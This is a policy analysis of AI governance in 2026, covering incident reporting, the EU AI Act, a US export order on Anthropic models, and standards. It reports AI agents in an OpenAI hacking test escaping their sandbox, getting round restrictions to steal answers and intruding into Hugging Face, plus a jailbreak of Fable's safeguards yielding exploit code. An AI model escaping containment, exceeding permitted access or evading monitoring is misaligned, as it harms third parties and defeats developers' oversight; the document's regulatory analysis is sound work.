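OpenAI appears to have told the EU in good time. Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, that means no later than 21 July. The briefing may not have included all the details the code requires in a report, and the officials were still expecting more information.

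According to Mission Local, California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody was injured, so only the category on deception could have applied. Arnold and Llerena think the agents arguably deceived OpenAI when they got round its restrictions to steal the answers. They think it is harder to show that the intrusion materially increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was limited.

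KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is probably too broad, because the law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

OpenAI may still have to tell California about this episode, because the state receives summaries of assessments of the risks from internal use, and a serious assessment could hardly ignore it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lists these summaries among the reports that developers submit confidentially. The public would not see them, and would not necessarily have seen an incident report either.

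The summit texts did not help, because they do not require anyone to report incidents. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia whose agencies used Hugging Face would have learned of the intrusion from the news.

Company disclosures are also a poor measure of how common such events are. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Other developers may have had no incidents, failed to detect them or chosen not to disclose them. OpenAI later asked California for a stricter law, which would also apply to competitors that have disclosed nothing.

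### Does the AI Act cover internal tests?

The EU entry in the table is "probably" because of the AI Act's research and development exemption. According to MLex (2026), the exemption does not cover real-world testing. The OpenAI agents began in a closed test and ended up in another company's servers.

The dispute is over whether to classify this test by what the developer planned or by what happened. OpenAI planned an isolated test, so if the plan counts, the exemption continues to apply after the isolation fails. This reading has some merit, because companies need to find out what dangerous models can do before releasing them, and heavy duties on internal tests might lead them to test less. If the result counts, the exemption ended when the agents reached a real system. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory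 black hole" for experimental agents that leave a controlled environment.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models. By the time MLex published its article in September, another incident involving OpenAI's models had become public, this time at a German website.

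The answer could also differ between the two models. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described only the prototype as a pre-release model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it hard to claim an exemption for models not yet on the market. A future escape might involve only prototypes. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face intrusion but may not cover future incidents.

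For reporting, the actual result seems the better test, because Hugging Face suffered the same damage whether or not the attacking model was on sale, and a report burdens the developer very little compared with a full set of legal duties. But the Act does not necessarily use that test, and only a court can settle whether it does.

### One report for several governments

A shared report would first need a common trigger. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should base reporting on what they would learn from an incident, whether or not it caused mass harm. They would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Their trigger would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion without debate over whether the agents meant to deceive anyone. It would also produce many more reports, so Arnold and Llerena want light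 requirements for most incidents and rules that regulators can narrow once they understand a type of event well.

The deadlines are easier to reconcile. If a company sent the same first notice everywhere within 72 hours, it would meet every deadline in the table except the EU's two days for critical infrastructure and California's 24 hours for imminent danger. Fuller reports could follow, as they already do under the code. However, all these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. The OpenAI agents finished their attack on 13 July, and the six days before OpenAI noticed did not count towards any deadline. A shared report should therefore state when the incident began, when the company detected it and when it was contained.

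The contents could come largely from the code, with some additions. Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders needed answered about the intrusion:

- how secure the sandbox was;
- what instructions and incentives the agents had;
- how the models differed from those on sale;
- how hard it was to stop them;
- whether there had been earlier incidents of the same kind.

The last of these should have its own field. Under the code, a company should report patterns and near misses that it found while monitoring a model after release. A prototype has not been released, so a company could leave out events like the notes in Artifactory unless it treated them as part of the chain that led to the incident. A shared reference number would also help officials match a victim's report with the developer's.

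Governments would also need legal permission to pass the report on. Arnold and Llerena explain that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. California's law, as published by the California Legislature, lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign regulators. The company could avoid the problem by sending each authority its own copy.

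The main objection is that wider sharing would expose security secrets. A good report on the Hugging Face intrusion would describe the flaws that the agents exploited, and other attackers could have used that description until the flaws were repaired. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Companies might respond by writing as little as possible, which would make the reports less useful to everyone.

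This is a strong reason to delay some details but a weaker reason to withhold the report. Hugging Face closed the two routes into its systems before describing them on 16 July. OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaws to the software's developer, and in late August it published a far more technical account than any of these laws would have required. A company could report in its first notice that a flaw exists and who is fixing it, but leave out how to exploit it. California already tells its officials to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before they pass reports on.

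Weaknesses in the models themselves are harder to handle because companies can't always repair them as they would a faulty server. If a report explained how agents avoided a company's monitoring, the method might work elsewhere for months. Such details should probably go only to authorities that can keep them secure and have the expertise to use them. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so governments can learn about recurring problems without exposing the company that found them.

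## Conflicts over who sees the evidence and who decides on release

A shared incident report can reach several governments only if the developer's own government lets the information out. In June 2026, the United States showed how much control it could exert when it barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to its two newest models. Few disagreements between the summits, the EU and national governments are this sharp, although people tend to call all of them conflicts. They fall into three groups:

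- **True conflicts.** A company cannot obey one rule without breaking another.
- **Differences in strictness.** One rule demands more than the other, so a company can obey both by doing extra work or by holding something back.
- **Political refusals.** A government declines to support an arrangement, or objects to somebody else's, but companies' legal duties stay the same.

| Case | Classification | Reason |
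|---|---|---|
| Seoul sends details to home governments, the EU code to the AI Office | Difference in strictness | The company can send them to both |
| US law forbids a company to show the AI Office a model that the AI Act entitles it to test | True conflict | The company must break one law |
| One government blocks a release that another permits | Difference in strictness | The company can obey both by not releasing |
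| The US and UK refuse to sign in Paris | Political refusal | No company's duties change |
| The US threatens tariffs over EU digital rules | Political refusal | American companies may still obey EU law |
| China wants a body open to all states | Political refusal | It concerns who writes the rules |
| The EU code covers copyright, the company pledges do not | Difference in strictness | No pledge stops a company from respecting copyright |

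### Two governments and one set of secrets

An American developer can share unpublished details with the US government, as it promised at Seoul, and still send the AI Office the documents that the EU code requires. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the code gives any one government an exclusive right to this information.

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that asks companies to provide new models to the US government 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The EU's AI Office receives the Model Report by the day of release. A company can meet both deadlines, but the US government would get the model itself, and before the AI Office has to receive the report.

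Security classification could keep some of the evidence from the AI Office. Trump's order divided the testing among several national security bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), instead of giving the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the International Network. If the NSA tested the model that could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, found an easy way round its filter and classified the finding, the company's staff could not legally include that finding in the Model Report.

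The code provides for this problem by letting companies cut information from the Model Report when national security law requires it. The company would therefore comply with both the code and American law. But the AI Office would judge the filter without the most important fact about it, and might not know that the fact existed.

Export rules are a more likely source of real conflict. The code's exception covers redactions in a document, but Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to the model itself, and the Act has no such exception for foreign export law. Even a written report might need an American licence, because US law counts information necessary for developing or using a controlled item as "technology". A detailed account of how a model's safeguards work could arguably count.

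The EU has already had trouble getting access to an American model. When Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it, while European cybersecurity agencies had little or no access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In late May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But the company told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, which cited CNBC.

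ENISA was finally testing Mythos 5 in September but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Bloomberg's source said the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either, so its early start in testing and close relationship with Washington had not secured lasting access.

ENISA wanted the model to help defend European networks. The AI Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access, and the Commission could not use that power until August, so this was not a true conflict. If the AI Office now formally demanded access to a model that Washington had restricted, the developer would have a much more serious problem.

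Trade secrecy is the weakest of the three obstacles. A company owns its trade secrets, so it can legally show them to a regulator. It may have difficulty sharing secrets that belong to someone else, such as a contractor that ran some of the tests, but it can usually address this in the contract.

Article 78 of the AI Act addresses worries about leaks. It requires officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets and source code, request only what they strictly need and keep it secure. It also protects national security interests and classified information. These rules are a good answer for a company that fears its competitors will see its methods, but they don't help a company whose government has forbidden the transfer, because an EU promise of confidentiality doesn't replace an American export licence.

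### The American restriction of June 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign access; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the requirement for both models |
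| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer and went only to partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one.

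Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic on 12 June. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg account that News Times (2026) republished. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked Americans from both models as well, but kept its older models available.

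Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

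Both powers already existed, but Lutnick used them in new ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked this power. The department had also never used the military intelligence rule against every foreigner regardless of country.

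Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The controls ended after 18 days, when a letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

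By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, quick notice of serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for government research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Nobody has published the test the models had to pass, so other developers can't tell whether the new filter or the promises mattered more.

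European customers lost access to Fable along with everyone else. A Commission spokesman said that emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version of Mythos while the order cut ENISA off. ENISA's access was still under negotiation, so it probably lost access it had been promised rather than access it already had.

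European researchers agree that the episode was a warning but draw opposite lessons. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe needs its own capable models because it could lose access to American ones at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats. A contract would help if a company decided to withdraw access, but it would not override an American export order.

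### Was the order justified?

The strongest argument for the order is that a government can't wait for perfect evidence about a powerful hacking tool. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. The Center for AI Safety argued that if people could easily break those safeguards, the risk might be large enough that a government would intervene if it came from any other technology. Stopping access for two weeks while experts checked would then be a small sacrifice.

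Anthropic replied that the danger was much smaller. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique worked only for narrow purposes and that the same standard would halt almost every new model. The company later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it reported that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged its old and new safeguards to be extremely strong.

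The procedure is harder to defend. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things and whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

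Nationality was also a poor proxy for danger. Read literally, the order would have let an American criminal use the technique while stopping a Canadian hospital from using Fable to check its own software. Even people who think the government was right to act quickly should want a rule based on what the model can do and who is likely to misuse it. Anthropic said it supports the government having the power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in law.

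### When two governments disagree about a release

The EU can also take a model off the market, but under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make binding any safeguards the provider offers.

| | US order of June 2026 | EU power under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep technology from foreign military intelligence | Enforce the Act and reduce systemic risk |
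| Whom it covers | Foreign nationals everywhere | The EU market |
| Procedure | A letter with immediate effect | Optional dialogue with the provider first |
| Use against a general-purpose model | 18 days | None by early December 2026 |

If the two governments disagree only about whether a company may release a model, the company can obey both. In June, EU law neither prevented Anthropic from selling Fable in Europe nor required it to. The Act allows the Commission to restrict a model's supply but not to order a company to resume it. If the Commission instead withdrew a model that Washington considered safe, the developer could keep selling it in the United States.

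The stricter decision therefore prevails wherever it applies. This is mostly good for safety, because no government can force a company to release a model that another government has blocked. But it gives the developer's home government far more power than other governments. The United States can shut off an American model worldwide, while the EU can remove it only from the European market.

A true conflict would have arisen if the AI Office had already had its full powers in June and had demanded access to Fable to test Amazon's technique. Most of the AI Office's staff are foreign nationals under American law, so Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties in the United States if it gave them access without a licence, and a European fine if it refused. Withdrawing the model from Europe might not have helped, because the AI Office could still have asked about the three days when it was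 on sale.

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick exempted named organisations from the licence requirement, so he could presumably exempt a foreign regulator too. The two governments could agree on this in advance, with conditions on security and on who sees the results. The AI Office would still depend on American permission, which Lutnick made clear he could withdraw, but a standing exemption would be much better than negotiating one during an emergency.

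The problem is unlikely to be limited to Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A European regulator that wants to test the most capable American models before or soon after release may find that the US government has already decided who can use them.

### American and British refusals

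The Paris statement imposed no regulation on anybody, and the United States and the United Kingdom broke no rule and changed no company's duties by refusing to sign it. That made it an odd target for JD Vance, the American vice-president, who told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The best version of his argument is that governments know little about which rules will work, and bad rules are hard to remove once companies and officials have organised themselves around them.

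The United States could endorse the New Delhi Declaration and reject global governance at the same summit because it accepts cooperation but objects to outside authority. An international regulator might be slow, and it could give China a say over American companies. The same administration later used a letter to shut down a commercial product worldwide, so it seems to object less to strict control of AI than to others exercising that control.

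Britain made nearly the opposite complaint about the Paris text, that it was too weak on global governance and national security. This was a reasonable objection from the host of Bletchley, because signing a text without those subjects could make it easier for later hosts to drop them. A year later, though, Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has even less on safety. Either its standards had changed or it had also had other reasons for refusing to sign in Paris.

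### Trade pressure on the EU

The United States objects more forcefully to EU digital rules than to summit texts. On 24 July 2026, the day after the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition law, Trump announced a formal trade investigation and predicted a "substantial" tariff (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The US Trade Representative had already named European companies, including Mistral AI, that might face fees or restrictions in a dispute over digital rules (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*).

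Infostart's *Üzenet Washingtonból* (2026) reports that in October the American ambassador Andrew Puzder warned of a "devastating" response if the EU restricted American companies such as SpaceX in its satellite services market. He accepted that Europe may protect sensitive government data, but did not accept that it may use regulation to make American companies less competitive.

None of these disputes began with the AI Act. The tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods that the Trade Representative proposed on 25 November concern excess manufacturing capacity rather than the Act, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*. But the formal proceedings that the Commission is considering against OpenAI and Anthropic could bring AI into the quarrel.

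The American case against the Act is strongest on costs. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, points out that the Act binds providers anywhere in the world whose models reach European users. American companies are the leading suppliers, so they bear much of the cost of compliance and the risk of fines. Nagrath argues that this could discourage investment in AI and make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China.

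The EU can answer that a country may set safety rules for products sold in its market, and that the EU's rules also bind Mistral and Chinese developers. American companies pay more because they sell more. Most of the leading ones have also signed the code, so they can't find its safety requirements wholly unreasonable. The American complaint would be much stronger if the Commission pursued American companies for failures it ignored in European ones.

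A tariff would put pressure on the EU, but Google and OpenAI could still legally comply with the Act. If Congress forbade American companies to give information to the AI Office, complying would break US law. Without such a law, the greater danger is that the Commission enforces the Act less strictly to avoid a trade war. Companies would have the same legal duties, but other governments would have less reason to trust that anyone had checked whether companies had met them.

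### China and the question of membership

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government supported discussions within the United Nations and opposed exclusive groups. It has since proposed a world AI cooperation organisation open to all states.

The best argument for this approach is that small groups make decisions for people who have no say in them. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration and is not a member of the International Network. The June order strengthens the argument, because it cut off America's allies as abruptly as its rivals. A country that relies on foreign models has good reason to want a forum where it can at least object.

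The argument has two weaknesses. China attended the Seoul summit and could have tried to sign the declaration, so it was not simply excluded. And a body open to everyone is a poor place to discuss how to get round a model's safeguards, since some members might want to use the method. It would be better suited to agreeing on definitions of dangerous capabilities and telling smaller countries about incidents than to handling the most sensitive test results.

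### Copyright

The EU code's Copyright chapter has no counterpart in the companies' Seoul or New Delhi commitments. The Paris statement lists intellectual property rights among the subjects for global reflection but sets out no specific actions for developers.

Under the chapter, a company that signs must:

- keep a policy for obeying EU copyright law and make somebody responsible for it;
- collect only material that it can lawfully access, without getting round paywalls;
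- respect machine-readable signals that a website's owner does not want its content used for training;
- reduce the risk that its model reproduces protected works;
- give copyright holders a contact for complaints.

The AI Act's preamble states that the duty to have a copyright policy should apply wherever the training took place. Suppose a company in Texas trains a model on articles from a newspaper that has blocked such use with a machine-readable signal. An American court might rule that this is fair use, but if the company sells the model in Europe, the AI Office can still ask why its copyright policy failed to respect the signal.

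The company can satisfy both legal systems by leaving the articles out, because American law may permit their use but does not require it. The two systems' copyright rules therefore differ in strictness, though meeting the stricter rules is expensive. Articles can't easily be removed from a model after training, so the company has to decide before collecting the data whether it wants to sell in Europe.

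Governments could reasonably raise copyright at a later summit, since authors in India or Nigeria may object to unpaid use of their work as much as authors in France do. But national copyright laws differ on basic points such as how long protection lasts, and a dispute about newspaper archives could easily take up time that governments need to discuss weapons and loss of control. For now, nothing a company does under its Seoul commitments counts towards the copyright part of the code, and the AI Office has to check compliance with that part separately.

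## Standards, crosswalks and mutual recognition

The Seoul commitments, the EU code and California's SB 53 overlap much more on severe risks than on copyright, so a company might hope to do its safety work once and have it count under all three. Governments can help by publishing a crosswalk between two frameworks, adopting the same standard, or recognising each other's tests and decisions. They have published many crosswalks, and the first European standard written for the AI Act took effect in October 2026. But no European standard covers general-purpose models, and the Act has no procedure for accepting a foreign authority's assessment of such a model.

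### Crosswalks

A crosswalk pairs the requirements of two frameworks and, if done carefully, also marks partial matches and gaps. Anyone can make one, but it does not change the duties under either framework.

*Crosswalk Documents*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists many tables that match the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with texts from Singapore, Japan and South Korea and with several international standards. Microsoft supplied the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI. NIST staff review each table before posting it, but NIST warns that a listing is not an endorsement and does not mean that either text fully covers the other.

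Singapore and the United States finished their first joint crosswalk in October 2023, matching NIST's framework with AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. IMDA (2023) announced that the two were "aligned". *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), goes further, saying the exercise "achieved" interoperability. This overstates the result, because the crosswalk only lets people compare the frameworks.

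The crosswalks between the American and Singaporean frameworks offer only a limited comparison. NIST and IMDA's *Crosswalk NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) matches one broad American item, on having policies for AI risk, with entries from nine Singaporean categories. NIST and IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which covers generative AI, consists of seven pages of paired code numbers. It pairs one Singaporean item, Accountability 9.10.1, with 19 American actions. A company that has completed that item may have done all 19 actions or only a little of each, and it has to read both frameworks to find out.

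Crosswalks to ISO/IEC 42001 have the same weakness. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches five of the standard's items on resources, from data to staff, with a single entry in AI Verify. Microsoft's table, which NIST hosts, matches the American requirement to keep an inventory of AI systems with the same items, but a company could document the data and computing power behind every system it runs without having a list of those systems.

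A revised crosswalk by the American standards committee INCITS (2025) is more precise. It shows whether all of a clause matches or only parts of it, and identifies a clause on communication and consultation that has no counterpart in NIST's framework.

Crosswalks mainly save companies reading time. Both frameworks in the 2025 table are voluntary, so there are few obligations to meet, although the AI Verify Foundation reported that the table would help businesses meet their "AI safety obligations in both countries". Crosswalks also go out of date. The only one on NIST's list that covers the AI Act dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and the list has none for the EU code.

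### One requirement in four frameworks

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI, including the EU code, the Seoul commitments and SB 53. It finds that all nine call for a risk assessment. ASEAN's 2024 guide does too, so a crosswalk that matched only headings would show these four frameworks in agreement. The table compares what each one calls for before a release.

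| | EU code | Seoul commitments | SB 53, large developers | ASEAN guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Systemic risks of a model | Severe risks of a model | Catastrophic risks of a model | Risks of an AI system, but not generative AI |
| Outside testers | Required, with two exceptions | Company considers their results as appropriate | Optional, but the company discloses their role | Not required |
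| Who sees the result | AI Office, in full | Public, in general terms | Public, in summary | No regulator |
| If the risk is too high | Hold the model back or add safeguards | Hold the model back or add safeguards | Follow the company's own framework | Supervise the system more closely |
| Penalty for ignoring it | Fine under the AI Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

A developer whose model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus can use most of its EU compliance work to help meet the Seoul commitments. It can also use its EU documentation for the summary of risk assessments that California requires it to publish by the time it releases the model, as METR (2026) explains in a comparison of frontier AI laws.

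Complying with California's law is not enough to meet the EU code, because the California law covers fewer risks and does not require outside testers. The law firm Freshfields describes the EU's system as highly prescriptive and built around documents that companies must submit to a regulator.

An ordinary crosswalk doesn't show this because each row reads the same in both directions. A more useful one would show separately, for each pair, whether the EU work meets California's requirements and whether the Californian work meets the EU's. Where the answer was "partly", it would list what was missing. The ASEAN column would have no match for the virus model, since the guide leaves out generative AI.

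### What a standard adds

A shared standard lets companies work from one text instead of comparing two. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known example for AI. To be certified, a company sets up a system for managing its AI, with risk assessments, impact assessments and objectives, and an outside body audits that system. Accreditation agencies check the auditors. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* describes one such accreditation scheme.

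The certificate is evidence of an orderly process and can reassure customers in many countries, but it does not show that a particular model is safe. The developer of the virus model could hold a valid certificate because it assesses risks on schedule and records the results, even if those results are alarming.

In the EU, the certificate also lacks the main legal benefit a standard can bring, which is the *presumption of conformity*. If a company follows a standard that has this status, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that the burden of proof then shifts to public authorities, which have to show that the company does not comply. Only a *harmonised standard* has this effect, and it has to pass through five stages:

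1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It specifies which legal requirements need standards, and by when.
2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes a draft. It prefers to build on an international standard, and agreements such as the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO let it adopt one in full or refer to it.
3. National standards bodies and other interested groups comment, and the national bodies normally vote.
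4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks it against the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that links each legal requirement to the relevant clauses.

A standard creates a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act only if it is cited in the Official Journal. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC standards do not create this presumption by themselves, whether they contain certifiable requirements or only guidance. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) adds that companies with the presumption must still comply with the law. An authority can still act if it finds a dangerous flaw.

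ISO/IEC 42001 did not become a harmonised standard for the Act's rules on quality management. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match what the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants. For example, BSI (2026), the British standards body, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent to the strategy for complying with the Act that Article 17 requires.

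JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision in the Official Journal. Companies that already use the international standard will probably have done much of the required work, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but they will not have the presumption of conformity.

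### Late standards, and none for general-purpose models

The other European standards are late. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026. The requested standards cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 25 activities in progress at JTC 21 in late 2025 and 15 published standards, some of them ISO/IEC texts adopted for Europe. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators gave the delay as one reason complying with the Act had been harder than expected.

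To save time, the standards bodies agreed in October 2025 to skip the final vote on some drafts if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. The changes also let a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the changes could undermine consensus. A complaint to the European Ombudsman followed questions about the standards bodies' transparency and the mix of experts on JTC 21. These concerns matter more for a harmonised standard than for ordinary guidance, because the people who write a harmonised standard help decide what counts as obeying the law.

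The standards requested by the European Commission concern the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and none is for general-purpose models. Under the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a request may also cover the duties on general-purpose models. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has delayed such a request so that it can test the code of practice first.

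The code was meant to fill this gap. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as a placeholder and puts the wait for standards at three years or more. The code gives companies weaker protection than a harmonised standard would, because signatories get no presumption of conformity. A company that follows a harmonised standard does get that presumption, which leaves the regulator to prove a breach.

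The code leaves a little room for international standards. In the preamble to the safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories recognise that they "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that those standards cover the chapter's provisions. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly support the commitments on assigning responsibilities and keeping records, but it would not help the virus model's developer decide how many novices to recruit for a study or how hard to attack the filter.

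An international standard on how to document a model test would be more useful. It could build on the International Network's guidance about what testers should record, and JTC 21 could then adopt it if the Commission asked for a standard on general-purpose models. That would give work that grew out of the Seoul summit legal weight in Europe without a treaty. The standard should leave out the test questions, because a three-year consensus process would produce questions that were already out of date for newer models.

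### Recognition

A mutual recognition agreement lets two governments accept each other's checks. They choose the products or activities it covers, and each names the laboratories or inspectors it trusts. The other side examines their competence and then accepts their findings. EU and American regulators, for example, can rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, so the company avoids a second inspection. The two countries' rules can differ, because a laboratory in one country can test a product against the other's requirements.

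The EU's mutual recognition agreements on product testing are binding treaties, and they take a long time to negotiate because each side has to trust the other's inspectors. The Policy Network on AI, however, groups mutual recognition agreements with declarations and guidelines as flexible, non-binding tools that are easy to apply but hard to enforce. That may be true of informal arrangements between AI institutes.

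An *equivalence decision* is quicker because one government can make it alone, by examining a foreign system and declaring that it gives comparable protection. Under EU data protection law, once the Commission finds a country's protection adequate, companies can send personal data there without extra safeguards. But they can lose that option suddenly. The EU's highest court struck down two such decisions for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, and companies that had relied on them had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

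Neither tool currently works for general-purpose models under the AI Act. Article 39 lets foreign bodies assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Act has no similar article for general-purpose models. Their providers do not need a certificate from an outside body, so there is none for a foreign regulator's approval to replace.

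The AI Office can still use a foreign assessment as evidence. Meta did not sign the code, so it has to prove its compliance in another way, and it could submit a British institute's test or a Californian risk report. This would give Meta some of the paperwork it needs but no legal certainty, because the Commission could reject the evidence.

### What California accepts

SB 53 goes further than the AI Act, but only for incident reports and federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's. The federal text must also be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require a report to California.

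A developer that wants to use this route declares its intention to the office. The state then treats the developer as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it complies with the federal ones. If it breaks the federal rules, it also breaks California's. The office can end the arrangement by withdrawing the designation.

The clause has had little to apply to, because there was still no federal framework for frontier AI in June 2026, according to CSIS. It also doesn't cover foreign law, so a developer that reported a serious incident to the AI Office within the EU's deadlines would still have to report it to California if it met the state's definition. California's legislators could extend the clause to foreign regimes, but the state would need a way to obtain reports filed abroad. Otherwise, it might not learn about incidents affecting its own residents.

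American states have reduced the need for mutual recognition mostly by copying each other's laws. New York's governor agreed to amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, although Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that some differences remain. Copying is easier than mutual recognition because each state keeps its own regulator, but companies still have to file in both states.

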